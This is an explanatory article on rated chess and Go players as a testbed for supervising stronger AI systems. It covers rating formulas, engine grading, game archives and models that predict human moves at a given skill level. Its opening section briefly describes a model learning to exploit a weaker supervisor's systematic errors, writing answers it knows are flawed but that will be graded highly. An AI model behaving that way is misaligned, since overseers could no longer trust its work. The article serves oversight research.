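# Rated human players in chess and Go as a testbed for supervising stronger AI systems

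## What do games with rated players offer research on supervising stronger systems?

Federations and websites have rated millions of chess and Go players, and computer programs now play both games far better than any person. AI safety researchers use the games, especially chess, as a small, well-measured model of the larger problem of how people can supervise a system that is better than they are at a task.

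*Core views on AI safety* (2023), in which the AI company Anthropic explains its reasons for concern, illustrates the difficulty of supervising a stronger system by noting that a grandmaster can easily detect a novice's bad moves, but a novice has great trouble detecting a grandmaster's. If the grandmaster gives up a knight, the novice cannot tell whether this is a slip or the start of an attack. Asking does not settle it, because the novice cannot check the explanation either. The novice can at least assume that the grandmaster is trying to win. A supervisor could not make a similar assumption about the kind of system that worries Anthropic, which is more competent than human experts and has goals that conflict with people's interests.

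Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let supervisors judge systems more capable than they are. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, count labels, reward signals and critiques as supervision, and ask that it stay reliable after models reach roughly human-level performance. Supervision can fail because the questions get hard or expert time gets expensive. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* treats systematic error in supervision as the most challenging case, since a capable model can learn the error. It compares such a model to a student who learns to write answers that a less intelligent teacher will mark highly, even though the student knows they are flawed.

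A more hopeful possibility is weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels, mistakes included, performs better than the supervisor. This happens when the model learns the task behind the faulty labels instead of just copying them. Researchers test for it by scoring the model against correct answers kept out of the training. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI ran the best-known test in 2023, with GPT-2 supervising GPT-4, and their tasks included chess puzzles.

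Sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, is an experimental design for testing oversight before anyone depends on it. The researcher picks a task that a model does better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts check how well they did only at the end. Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version in which ten people answered hard multiple-choice questions with the help of an unreliable chatbot, and existing answer keys took the experts' place. The assisted participants beat the chatbot alone by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36 points.

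In that experiment, one of the five participants on each of the two tasks turned out to know too much to stand in for a non-expert. On exam questions this person scored 84% unaided, against 57% for the others; on a timed reading task the figures were 89% and 49%. Both outliers also beat the model's best result, so the researchers excluded them from the analysis. This was reasonable, because someone who outscores the model isn't playing the part of a non-expert, but it meant removing a fifth of a very small sample after seeing the scores. With chess players, they could have selected participants by rating before the experiment began.

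Rated games measure skill at every level, so an experimenter can pair a beginner with a club player, or a club player with a master, and widen the gap in steps. Most other fields offer only a rough division into experts and everyone else. Players also leave a record of every move they chose, in games they were trying to win and with no researcher watching. A program stronger than all of them can then grade each move using some computing time. Maia Chess' *Introducing Maia* (2020), which presents a program that predicts the moves of players at a given rating, reports that chess engines had definitively surpassed all human ability by 2005. People kept playing in record numbers, so chess became one of the first fields with both superhuman programs and a large, active human population.

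Rated players and engines let researchers set up a sandwiching experiment at any skill level, with a weaker player as supervisor, a stronger player or program under supervision, and an engine as the expert. The design can't be used to supervise the strongest engine available, because no stronger player exists to check it.

### What a rating gap predicts

The Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, gives a rating its meaning through a prediction about results. Milvang (2024), in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, sets out the formula. If one player's rating exceeds the other's by *D* points, the stronger player's expected score is

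E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. Equal players each expect 0.5. For a gap of 200 points, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, so E = 1/1.316, or about 0.76. For a gap of 400 points, 10^(−1) is 0.1, and E = 1/1.1, or about 0.91. Over a hundred games the player who is 400 points weaker can expect to collect about nine points.

Expected score counts a draw as half a win, so it differs from the chance of winning. In Milvang's data, when White was rated about 2500 and Black about 2300, White won 69.3% of games, drew 17.3% and lost 13.4%, for a score of 78%. The formula gives 76%, but it ignores the advantage of moving first. Milvang estimated that advantage at 19 rating points in games between players rated around 1800 and 36 points around 2400.

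After each game, a player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where K sets the speed of adjustment. Under the regulations of FIDE (2023), the International Chess Federation, K is 40 for newcomers, 20 for most established players and 10 for those who have reached 2400. A player with a K of 20 gains about 15 points for beating someone 200 points stronger and drops about 5 for losing to them. FIDE takes expected scores from a printed table instead of calculating them with the formula, and the two differ slightly. The table gives the stronger player 0.76 for a 200-point gap and 0.92 for a 400-point gap. For players below 2650, FIDE counts any gap above 400 points as 400.

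That last rule matters more for oversight research than for tournaments. The gaps of interest are often 800 points or more, where the formula puts the weaker player's expected score at about 1%. Testing that prediction directly takes a great many games between such mismatched players. In practice, a large gap is estimated mostly through chains of players rated in between, and it is less certain than a gap of 200 points.

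Real results do not always follow the expected-score curve either. Milvang's earlier analysis of 53,305 tournaments from 2010 to 2014 found that outcomes did not match FIDE's table. On 1 March 2024, FIDE compressed its ratings so that results would match the table again, moving every player rated between 1000 and 2000 forty percent of the way towards 2000. A player rated 1500 became 1700, and a player rated 1700 became 1820. The gap between them shrank from 200 points to 120, and the stronger player's expected score fell from 0.76 to about 0.67, though neither player's skill had changed. Anyone comparing studies that use FIDE ratings from before and after that date has to account for the change.

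Elo's formula also treats every rating as equally reliable, whether it is based on five games or five thousand. Glickman (2000), in *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition*, calls this the system's fundamental weakness. His alternative, Glicko, gives each player a second number, the ratings deviation (RD), which measures the rating's uncertainty. A player rated 1850 with an RD of 50 probably has a true strength between 1750 and 1950, two deviations either way. The RD shrinks as a player completes games and grows while the player is inactive. After each game, the rating of a player with a large RD changes a lot, while the opponent's rating changes little.

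The uncertainty enters the prediction as well. In Glickman, in *Glicko-Boost*, a later extension of the system, the expected score (leaving aside the advantage of White) is approximately

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−g·D/400)), with g = 1 / √(1 + 3q²R²/π²)

where q is ln(10)/400, about 0.00576, and R² is the sum of the two players' squared RDs. The factor g lies between 0 and 1 and pulls the prediction towards an even score. Take the 200-point gap again. If both players have an RD of 50, g is 0.98 and the stronger one's expected score is 0.75. If both are new to the system and have an RD of 250, g falls to 0.67 and the expected score to 0.68. Glicko-2, the version from 2000, adds a measure of volatility, so that a run of surprising results moves a rating faster than usual.

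The chess website Lichess uses Glicko-2, Chess.com uses Glicko-1 and FIDE uses Elo, according to Lichess' *Chess rating systems*. Their ratings can't be compared directly, but this is only partly because the methods differ. All of these systems predict results from the difference between two ratings, so adding 300 points to everyone on a site wouldn't change any prediction. A rating therefore only places a player relative to others in the same pool. On Lichess, new players start at 1500, and the median player is close to that figure. FIDE publishes no rating below 1400, so a player rated 1500 there is near the bottom of the list. Researchers who report on "1500-rated players" therefore need to name the pool. Even within one pool, a rating leaves out much about how a person plays.

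### What a move costs

A chess engine searches possible continuations of a position and scores it in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A score of +100 means White has an advantage worth about one extra pawn. Centipawns are useful to programmers but measure human error poorly. As Lichess explains in its account of move accuracy, losing 300 centipawns is a major blunder in an equal position but makes almost no difference in one that is already won.

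The remedy is to turn the score into a chance of winning first. Lichess fitted a curve to real games, and in simplified form it reads

WR(cp) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.00368·cp))

where cp is the score in centipawns from the point of view of the player in question. A score of 0 gives 50%. At +100 the exponent is −0.368, e^(−0.368) is about 0.69, and the chance of winning is 1/1.69, or 59%. At −100 it is 41%. A move that takes its player from +100 to −100 has therefore cost 18 percentage points. This quantity is the win-probability loss, and one common convention calls a move a blunder when the loss reaches 10 points, so this move qualifies easily.

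The curve deals with the 300-centipawn puzzle too. Falling from 0 to −300 costs 25 points. Falling from +1200 to +900 costs about 2.

Scores for individual moves are useful because a game's result is weak evidence of how good each move was. In a sample record that Lichess publishes with its game archive, a player rated 2100 has White against one rated 2000. White's eleventh move takes the evaluation from −0.12 pawns to −3.15, and White's chance of winning drops from 49% to 24%. A move later, Black makes a mistake of the same size and the evaluation returns to −0.12. White promptly blunders again and soon afterwards loses on time. A researcher with only the result would know that White lost, but not that Black had given back the advantage between White's two blunders.

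The winning probability assigned to a position depends on who is expected to play it out. Lichess uses games among players rated 2300 as its benchmark, so its 59% for a one-pawn advantage applies to strong, evenly matched players. Two beginners would convert that advantage less reliably, and two engines would convert it more reliably. A Lichess forum user pointed out in *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?* that on the official scale of Stockfish, the engine Lichess uses, +1.00 means a 50% chance of a win, with nearly all the remaining games drawn. Counting draws as half, that is a score of about 75%. A fixed threshold for blunders will therefore flag different moves on the Lichess and Stockfish scales.

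Engine scores also measure how good a move is, but not how hard it was to find. Lichess notes this limitation in its own accuracy score, which converts each win-probability loss into a percentage. Accuracy tends to fall in complicated positions, where anyone might go wrong, and to rise in one-sided ones, where most moves barely change the win probability. Stronger players often seek complicated positions, so a higher rating does not always mean higher accuracy. A study of oversight therefore cannot directly compare the accuracy scores of supervisors who see different positions.

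### How good is the answer key?

Modern chess engines are very good but still imperfect in most positions. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) calls them "decisively superhuman", yet its results show that even the best of them could be surpassed. Adding the paper's new neural-network design to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that usually finished just behind Stockfish, raised its strength by more than 100 Elo points. Versions of the improved engine then beat Stockfish in major computer tournaments. Under the Elo formula, a 100-point advantage means an expected score of 0.64, so the older engine must have been choosing inferior moves fairly often by the newer one's standard.

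The marks also depend on how long the engine runs and how it divides its search among candidate moves. Lichess publishes a sample position with several Stockfish evaluations. The deepest search gives White +311 centipawns and ranks a bishop move first. A shallower search, which had to rank three candidate moves at once, gives +190 and ranks a pawn move first, with the bishop move only four centipawns behind. On the Lichess curve, those scores correspond to winning chances of 76% and 67%. The nine-point gap, from one engine on one position, is nearly large enough to count as a blunder. Lichess chose this sample to illustrate a file format, so it can't support a general conclusion, but it suggests that researchers should trust an engine's evaluation of a large loss more than its ranking of two moves with close scores.

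Exact answers exist only for positions with few pieces left. An endgame tablebase lists the outcome of every such position under perfect play by both sides. Programmers build one backwards from all the checkmates. They find the positions from which a player can force a checkmate in a single move, then repeat the step from those positions until they find no new ones. The remaining positions are draws. revoof's Lichess announcement, *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, credits Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man with the first free tablebase for all positions of up to seven pieces, kings included. Guo finished it in 2018, and it covers some 424 trillion positions in about 17 TiB of files. In February 2026, Lichess' *Op1* added a partial eight-piece tablebase, made in collaboration with Marc Bourzutschky. It takes up 63 TiB and covers a large share of the eight-piece positions that come up in practice.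 A game starts with thirty-two pieces, so nearly all opening and middlegame positions have far too many pieces for these tablebases.

Tablebases offer a way to check the engines, at least in positions with few pieces. In *Tablebase suggestion*, a thread on the computer-chess forum TalkChess, a user reported 50,000 fast games between Stockfish and a copy with access to six-piece tablebases. The copy scored about one Elo point higher, which is within the margin of error. So Stockfish seems to play these endings well enough that perfect information hardly changes its results. The test is indirect, though, because many games end before only six pieces remain, and an engine can misjudge a position without changing the game's result.

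In experiments, an engine is a reliable judge of players far below its level, whose errors are usually big, but a much less reliable judge of another engine. A researcher who needs certainty about a particular answer can restrict the experiment to endgames that a tablebase covers, but this leaves out most of what makes chess hard.

### The records

The largest open collection comes from Lichess, a free chess site that releases its games monthly. By the end of June 2026 the archive held 7,949,495,674 rated games of standard chess dating back to January 2013, including about 86 million added in June alone. The files take up 2.51 TB compressed and roughly seven times that unpacked. Each game record includes both players' ratings, the moves and the result, and records since April 2017 also include the time left on each clock. About 6% of the games, or several hundred million, include Stockfish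 evaluations. A separate file holds evaluations of 394,669,566 positions.

Lichess reports that its archive contains wrong results from a database outage in March 2021, unreliable evaluations from parts of 2016 and 2020, and some rated games from before March 2016 that people played against themselves. Lichess tags accounts that use its interface for automated play, so researchers can remove these declared programs before studying human decisions.

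There are also 6,057,356 rated puzzles. Each asks for a sequence of moves, with only one correct move at every step, except that any checkmate counts. Lichess rates puzzles by treating each attempt as a game, which the person wins by solving the puzzle and loses by failing, and it updates both ratings afterwards. A person should therefore solve a puzzle with the same rating as theirs about half the time. Few sets of exam questions measure difficulty on the same scale as the ability of the people answering, as these puzzles do. This lets an experimenter pick problems just above a supervisor's level.

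Go also has a rated population, with an older system of ranks. Beginners start at around 30 kyu and count down to 1 kyu as they improve, then move to 1 dan and count up, reaching as high as 9 dan on the main servers. One rank corresponds roughly to one handicap stone, an extra stone the weaker player has on the board at the start, so about four stones should make a game even between players four ranks apart. Servers such as OGS, KGS and Fox keep records of their games, but each sets its own ranks, so a 3 dan on one is not necessarily a 3 dan on another. Play is usually graded with KataGo, an open-source engine that estimates both the chance of winning and the expected margin in points. Go has no equivalent of chess tablebases for its full board, because stones accumulate as the game goes on, and exact solutions exist only for very small boards.

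A few other games share some of these properties. Shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, has ranked players and superhuman engines, but captured pieces return to play, so the board never empties enough for a tablebase to be practical. StarCraft II, a real-time strategy game, has a large ranked population, and DeepMind's program AlphaStar reached its top league in 2019. But players act continuously and cannot see most of what their opponent is doing, so it is much harder to measure how much any one decision hurt a player's chances. In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate alliances and then move in secret. This makes it closer than chess to supervising an AI system that talks and might mislead, and Meta's program Cicero placed in the top tenth of an online league's regular players in 2022. But far fewer people play Diplomacy for a rating, and no engine can reliably evaluate a broken promise.

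## How well can a model predict the moves of a player at a given rating?

On a test set that several research groups use, the best model, Maia-3, has a top prediction that matches the human's move in 57.1% of positions. This measure is called move-matching accuracy. Maia-3 bases its predictions on the board, the recent moves and both players' ratings.

A model that predicts the moves of players at a given rating could stand in for a weak supervisor in an oversight experiment. The experimenter could choose the rating and wouldn't need to recruit anyone. This only works if the model makes the mistakes that people at that rating make. It is much easier to build a program that just loses as often as a 1500-rated player, and chess sites have long used such programs.

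### Why weakened engines make poor imitations

The usual way to weaken an engine is to limit its depth, or how far ahead it looks. Lichess, for example, offers eight depth-limited versions of Stockfish as opponents. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) tested fifteen such versions, with depth limits from 1 to 15, on positions from Lichess games between players rated 1100 to 1999. The versions matched the human move 33% to 41% of the time. All of them, even the depth-1 version, predicted the moves of 1900-rated players better than those of 1100-rated players.

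Weakening the engine also did not make it better at predicting weaker players. Stockfish predicted 39.1% of the moves of 1900-rated players at depth 1, 35.4% at depth 5 and 41.1% at depth 15. The strongest version available is therefore the best Stockfish predictor of a fairly weak player, although it plays far better than that player. Maia Chess describes the play of the weakened versions as regular Stockfish chess with a lot of noise.

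The likely reason is that engines and people make different kinds of mistakes. A depth-limited engine searches the legal moves systematically up to its limit, so it errs when a move's consequences appear just beyond that limit. People look at the few moves that catch their eye, sometimes calculate one of them far ahead, and overlook the rest.

Leela Chess Zero looked more promising because commentators had found its style more human. It learns by playing against itself, so versions saved earlier in training are weaker. McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested versions from eight stages. The best matched 46% of human moves, but accuracy barely changed with the player's rating. One mid-strength version matched 40% of moves by players rated 1100, 1500 and 1900 alike, so it wasn't imitating any one of these groups.

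### Maia and its test

McIlroy-Young and colleagues then trained Leela's type of network on human games instead. Their model, Maia, is a set of nine networks, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100–1199 to 1900–1999. Each network trained on 12 million games from its own band to predict the human's next move rather than the best move. It takes in the position and the twelve half-moves before it (a half-move is one move by one player) and outputs the move it gives the highest probability, without searching ahead.

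The test had nine parts, one per rating band. Each part used 10,000 games between players in the same band, from a month that the researchers had kept out of training. They left out the fastest games and the first ten half-moves of every game, which players often know by heart. They also left out any move by a player with less than 30 seconds left, since people in time trouble move almost at random. About 500,000 positions remained in each part. Every network then predicted the moves in all nine parts. A good imitation of 1500-rated players should have high accuracy overall and be most accurate near 1500.

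Each of the nine networks predicted moves most accurately at or near the rating band it was trained on, usually one band higher. The researchers list the best scores for five of the networks, which range from 50.8% to 52.9%. Even in the worst pairing, the 1900 network predicted 46% of the moves of 1100-rated players correctly, which equals Leela's best result in any band.

Maia Chess concludes from the peaks that there is such a thing as an "1100-rated style". If weak players only mixed good moves with random blunders, no network could have learned to predict them in particular. In one of the paper's examples, White can push a pawn to attack the queen, which is tempting but throws away most of a large advantage. The networks for 1100 to 1400 predict the push, which White played in the game, while those for 1500 and above predict the correct capture.

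But positions like that are exceptions. McIlroy-Young and colleagues compared the networks and found that the least similar pair chose the same move in 65% of positions, and the most similar pair in 79%. Most of what a Maia network predicts is common to players at every level Maia covers. High accuracy therefore does not prove a model has captured what distinguishes players at a given rating, and the peaks are better evidence.

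### Predicting the blunder before it happens

When a player makes a terrible blunder, Maia predicts the exact move about a quarter of the time. To warn a player, an assistant instead needs to predict whether they are likely to go wrong in a position, whatever the wrong move is. McIlroy-Young and colleagues treated this as a separate task. Using the 10-point threshold for a blunder, they trained new networks on 182 million blunders and 272 million other moves.

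The test set held equal numbers of blunders and non-blunders, so guessing would score 50%. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached 56.4% from the board alone. A deep network reached 67.7%, and 71.7% when it also had the ratings, the clock times and the engine's score of the position. The researchers also tried to predict blunders with the Maia networks, which predict moves, but the networks specialized for blunders did far better.

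An accuracy of 71.7% on a balanced test is less useful in real games, where most moves are not blunders. If one move in twenty were a blunder, and the network were right 72% of the time on both blunders and sound moves, then out of 1,000 moves it would flag 36 of the 50 blunders and 266 of the 950 sound moves. Only about 12% of its warnings would be right.

Groups are easier to predict than individuals. For positions that had come up more than ten times, the researchers' best network predicted with 76.9% accuracy whether more than a tenth of the players who faced them had blundered. The researchers suggest that grouping the decisions reduces noise. Nearly all of these positions came from openings and endings, because the same positions rarely recur in the middle of a game.

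### One model for all ratings

Nine separate networks can make inconsistent predictions. They might predict that players at one level will find the right move, players at the next will miss it, and players at the level after that will find it again, although people rarely improve like that. In *Maia-2*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) therefore trained a single model on 169 million games across all levels, with the ratings of the player to move and the opponent as inputs. Giving a model a rating so that it predicts moves typical of that rating is called skill conditioning.

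In Maia-2 the ratings change which features of the position matter. A first network turns the board into a set of feature maps, 8-by-8 grids that record where some learned pattern appears. An attention layer then combines the maps. For each map it computes a vector called a query, which determines how much the other maps contribute. Tang and colleagues add the ratings to the query:

Q\* = Q + (e_a ⊕ e_o)W\*

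Here e_a and e_o are learned vectors for the rating bands of the active player and the opponent, ⊕ joins them end to end, and W\* is a learned matrix that converts the result to the size of the query. The same board can therefore produce different weights at different ratings. A map that registers a distant threat could get a large weight at 1900 and almost none at 1100. These weights don't show how much chess knowledge the model keeps internally when it predicts weak play.

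Tang and colleagues call a model's predictions coherent if they change sensibly as the rating rises, and they measure this in two ways. Predictions for a position are monotonic if the model gives the correct move a higher probability at each step up in rating, which happens in 27% of positions with Maia-2 and 1% with the original Maia. They are transitional if the model predicts a wrong move up to some rating and the correct move at every rating above it, which happens in about 22% of positions with Maia-2 and 17% with Maia.

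More coherent predictions aren't always more accurate. Some traps only catch players who are good enough to notice the bait, so the true chance of a correct move may fall before it rises as ratings increase. Tang and colleagues did not force the predictions to be coherent, so that the model could still learn such patterns. They also found that changing the player's own rating altered up to 22% of predicted moves, while changing the opponent's rating altered at most 6%.

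### Reading a game as a sequence of moves

Maia-2 uses only the current position. In principle that is enough to find the best move, because under the rules of chess, earlier moves have almost no effect on which move is best now. Earlier moves can still help predict what a person will play, because they reveal the player's plans and weaknesses.

Zhong, Huang and Greenberg (2025), in *Predicting Human Chess Moves*, treated games as text and trained seven n-gram models, which predicted each move from the previous four without using the board position. Each model covered one rating group, from below 1000 to above 2250. To guess the group behind a new game, they chose the model that gave its moves the highest probability. This was right 31.7% of the time after 16 half-moves, against 14% for guessing among seven groups of equal size. With 100 half-moves, accuracy fell to 26.8% overall and from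 43.3% to 15.3% for the strongest group. Without the board, a model seems to identify strong players mostly by their openings, which the Maia test leaves out. The n-gram models don't include the rules of chess, so they can propose illegal moves.

*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea with a much more powerful model, Allie. Allie is a Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and its training started from the weights of the language model GPT-2. Its vocabulary consists of the 1,968 possible chess moves plus symbols for information such as the time limit. Given both players' ratings and all the moves so far, it predicts the next move much as a language model predicts the next word. It learned from 91 million blitz games, in which each player usually has three to five minutes for the whole game.

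Allie has three outputs: a probability for each move, the number of seconds a human would think about it, and the expected result of the game. Training adds up the errors of all three. For each move in a game, the loss is

−log p(m) + (t̂ − t)² + (v̂ − v)²

where p(m) is the probability Allie gave to the move the human played, t̂ and t are the predicted and actual thinking times, and v̂ and v are the predicted and actual results, with 1 for a White win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a Black win. The predicted thinking times correlate with the real ones at 0.697, although they tend to be too short. Resigning is one more symbol in the vocabulary. Allie resigns in 86.4% of the positions where the human did, and in only 0.1% of those where the human played on.

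### Maia-3 and the shared test

Monroe and colleagues, whose network design also strengthened the Leela engine, argue that a list of moves is an awkward way to describe a board because the model has to work out where the pieces are. Maia-3 instead treats each of the 64 squares as a token, the basic unit that a Transformer processes. Each token records which piece, if any, is on the square now and which was there in each of the seven previous positions. The model also computes from the position how strongly each pair of squares should affect one another. Even distant squares can matter to each other, since a bishop can move between opposite corners in a single turn. Adding this computation to a small version of the model raised its accuracy from 54.7% to 55.4%.

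Maia-3 represents a rating as a blend of two learned vectors, one for a rating of 0 and one for 5000. For a rating k, the blend is

e_k = g·e_weak + (1 − g)·e_strong, with g = (5000 − k)/5000

For a 1500-rated player, g is 3500/5000, or 0.7, so the vector is 70% weak and 30% strong. At 1600 the shares are 68% and 32%. Players with similar ratings get similar vectors, so what the model learns from games at 1500 carries over to 1510 without rating bands. Monroe and colleagues took this method from Allie, whose endpoints are 500 and 3000. The model attaches both players' vectors to every square.

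The formula accepts any rating, but the training data do not support all ratings equally. Maia-3 was trained on roughly equal numbers of games from each 100-point band up to 2600, with all higher ratings grouped into one band. In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) raised both players' ratings from 2400 to 3200 in a fixed middlegame position, and the probability of Maia-3's favourite move fell from 0.65 to 0.27, a drop that the training data in that range cannot justify.

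Zhang and colleagues built the test set that allows a fair comparison of these models. It contains 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games played in 2022, with similar numbers of games in each 100-point rating band. Like the Maia test, it leaves out each player's first five moves and moves made with under 30 seconds left. The margin of error on each result is about 0.1 percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy on the Allie test set | Parameters | Searches ahead |
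|---|---|---|---|
| Maia (network nearest to the player's rating) | 51.6% | 92 million in nine networks | No |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% | 23 million | No |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.7% | 175 billion | No |
| Allie | 55.7% | 355 million | No |
| Allie with adaptive search | 55.9% | 355 million | Yes |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% | 79 million | No |

GPT-3.5, a general language model from OpenAI that nobody is known to have trained specifically for chess, beat both older specialized systems, Maia and Maia-2. This is partly because the test puts them at a disadvantage. It gives equal weight to high ratings, while Maia stops at 1999 and Maia-2 groups everyone above 2000 into one band. Tang and colleagues also trained Maia-2 on slower games than the blitz in this test. Monroe and colleagues list the version of Maia in their comparison as having no move history, which Maia's designers found added about three points. If the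 test did give Maia only the current position, its 51.6% score understates how well it can predict moves.

The value of giving a model past positions is clearer in a controlled comparison. Monroe and colleagues trained a small Maia-3 with no past positions, and it predicted 54.0% of moves correctly. With seven past positions it reached 55.4%, and with 31 it did no better. The gain was largest for weak players.

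### Why 100% is out of reach

Players at the same rating do not all choose the same move. Suppose that in some position 50% of 1500-rated players capture, 30% retreat and 20% push a pawn. The best a model can do is predict the capture, which is right half the time. The highest possible accuracy is therefore the share of players who choose the most popular move, averaged over all positions. This limit is hard to measure directly because most positions occur only once.

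Monroe and colleagues estimate the limit on prediction accuracy from the point where their models stop improving. At low and middle ratings, accuracy levels off at around 50%. They argue that weak play is simple but inconsistent, so a better model has little left to learn, and much of the play is unpredictable for any model. Strong players are more consistent, but the reasons for their moves are harder to work out. In line with this, making the model larger helped several times more on strong players than on weak ones. However, 50% may not be the limit, because a different kind of model might find patterns that this one misses.

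The limit on prediction accuracy also depends on what the model knows about the player. Past moves raise it a little, and the player's identity raises it much more. Maia Chess reports up to 65% accuracy for networks tuned to one person. Some uncertainty would remain even then, because the same person may choose a different move when they see a position again.

### What top-move accuracy misses

Move-matching accuracy measures only how often the model's first choice matches the player's move. If one model gave the player's move a 40% chance and another gave it 1%, but both ranked a different move first, both score zero. Perplexity takes these probabilities into account. It is the exponential of the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the move the human played. A perplexity of 4 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among four equally likely moves. In Tang and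 colleagues' tests, Maia-2 averaged 4.07 and the best of the original Maia networks 4.67.

Accuracy also counts all misses equally, but one bad miss in a game can outweigh forty good predictions. Zhang and colleagues showed how much this matters by having different programs play 7,483 blitz games against 2,412 people on Lichess. A program that imitates its opponent's level perfectly should score 50% against everyone. They calculated each program's performance rating against opponents of a given strength, and how far that rating was on average from the opponents' own ratings.

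| Program | Accuracy on the Allie test set | Performance against 2500-rated players | Average error in level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia (nearest network) | 51.6% | 2138 | 146 points |
| Allie, no search | 55.7% | 2136 | 127 points |
| Allie, fixed search | 55.9% | 2318 | 80 points |
| Allie, adaptive search | 55.9% | 2528 | 49 points |

Allie without search matched human moves four percentage points more often than Maia did, but was no stronger against 2500-rated players. Two other versions of Allie used search. The fixed-search version examined 50 continuations before every move. The adaptive-search version examined the same number on average, but varied it in proportion to how long a human would think, so critical positions got more. The two versions matched human moves equally often, yet their strength against 2500-rated players differed by 210 rating points.

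Accuracy can hide such differences. In these games, Allie without search sampled its moves from the predicted probabilities. If it had a 2% chance on each move of making a blunder that a 2500-rated player would never make, its accuracy would barely change, but the chance of at least one such blunder in forty moves would be 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%.

Players who faced Allie often complained that it blundered late in the game, although that is when it predicts human moves most accurately. They knew they were playing a program, which may have affected their judgement. But both observations could be right, because late positions often leave only one sensible move, which is easy to predict, and a single mistake can decide the result.

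A model that always plays its most probable move leaves out mistakes that real players make. If each player in a group blunders in their own way, no single blunder is the most popular move. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, note that the weakest Maia networks appear to outplay the people they imitate when the networks stick closely to their top choices. An experimenter who wants a realistic weak supervisor should therefore sample moves from the model's whole distribution, and check its game results as well as how accurately it predicts moves.

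### Search that stays close to human play

McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that searching ahead made Maia's predictions 5 to 10 percentage points worse. This is surprising, since people do look ahead. Jacob and colleagues showed that search can help if it has a reason to stay near human habits. They started from the same Maia networks and used Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly tries out continuations and spends more effort on the promising ones. For each position *s*, this kind of search approximately finds the move probabilities π that maximize

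Σ_a Q(s,a)·π(a) − λ·D_KL(τ ‖ π)

The first term is the expected result, where Q(s,a) is the estimated value of move *a*. The second is a penalty for departing from τ, the human-trained network's move probabilities. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It is zero when they are equal and grows without limit as π approaches zero for any move that humans sometimes play. Researchers can adjust λ, the strength of the penalty, through a search setting.

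The solution is π(a) = λτ(a)/(α − Q(s,a)), where the constant α makes the probabilities add up to 1. For example, a position might have three moves. The natural move has a human probability of 0.60 and an expected score of 0.30. A quieter move has a probability of 0.35 and an expected score of 0.50. The engine's choice, which people rarely see, has a probability of 0.05 and an expected score of 0.55.

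| Strength of penalty (λ) | Natural move | Quieter move | Engine's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.91 |

The search hardly changes the human prediction when the penalty is strong, and plays like an engine when it is very weak. With a penalty in between, it switches to the quieter move, which many people would play anyway and which is nearly as good as the engine's choice. Play becomes stronger because the search filters out popular moves that turn out badly, but it stays human-like because a rare move needs a large advantage to overcome its low starting probability.

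Jacob and colleagues measured both effects on their own test data. With a search of 50 continuations and the best setting for each network, accuracy rose from 51.1% to 51.3% for chess players rated 1100 and from 53.2% to 54.3% for those rated 1900. The larger gain at the higher rating fits the idea that stronger players calculate more. In Go, a network they had trained on professional games improved from 57.8% to 58.5%. With some settings, a network using search won more than 90% of games against the same network without search and still predicted human moves better. With the weakest penalty they tried, accuracy fell below that of the networks without search, which suggests that the earlier failure with Maia was due to the settings.

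Carlson tested that idea on online blitz players rated above 3000. His system, Matilda, takes the sixteen moves to which Maia-3 gives the highest probability, has Stockfish score each one, and uses a small network to adjust Maia-3's probabilities. This raised top-move accuracy from 60.1% to 66.1%, while an otherwise identical system that lacked Stockfish's scores barely improved on Maia-3. Most of the benefit came from positions where the human played Stockfish's top move, and it was especially large where Maia-3's most probable move was a tactical mistake that the human avoided. Where the human played something other than Stockfish's top move, the engine scores made the prediction slightly worse.

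Another possible explanation for such a pattern is that some of these players were secretly using an engine. Carlson found that declared bots and accounts that Lichess had flagged for breaking its rules made up 76% to 98% of the raw data above a rating of 3000. He removed them all, but he could not remove cheats whom Lichess had never caught. The best evidence against cheating as the explanation comes from Go.

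### Predicting human moves in Go

In July 2024 David Wu, the developer of KataGo, released a network that predicts human moves in Go. It was trained on many human games across ranks and periods. According to the forum announcement *KataGo v1.15.x*, users can have it imitate a player of a given rank or a professional from a given year, as far back as 1800. The year matters because professional opening styles have changed a great deal. KataGo's *Extra Networks* suggests using the network to estimate a player's rank or to find mistakes for a student to review.

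KataGo's release notes, *New Human-like Play and Analysis*, show how the model's predictions change with rank. In one position, it predicts that a 20 kyu player, close to a beginner, will simply follow the opponent's last move. At 1 dan it predicts moves that make good local shape. At 9 dan its top prediction is a strike at a specific weak point, which analysis confirms as one of the best moves on the board. According to the notes, the predictions are like a top player's first instinct, without any calculation, so they will be less accurate for high dan players, who calculate well.

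Carlson measured the network's accuracy while extending Matilda to Go. In games from 2005 to 2015, its first choice matched 52.3% of moves by amateurs ranked 5 to 6 dan and 53.5% of moves by those ranked 7 dan or higher. For professionals, it matched 52.1% in 2014–15 and 55.5% in 2025. Each figure comes from 13,000 to 20,000 moves. A Go board has 361 points, and most positions offer far more legal moves than in chess, so similar accuracies in the two games mean that Go players concentrate their choices on a small share of the legal moves.

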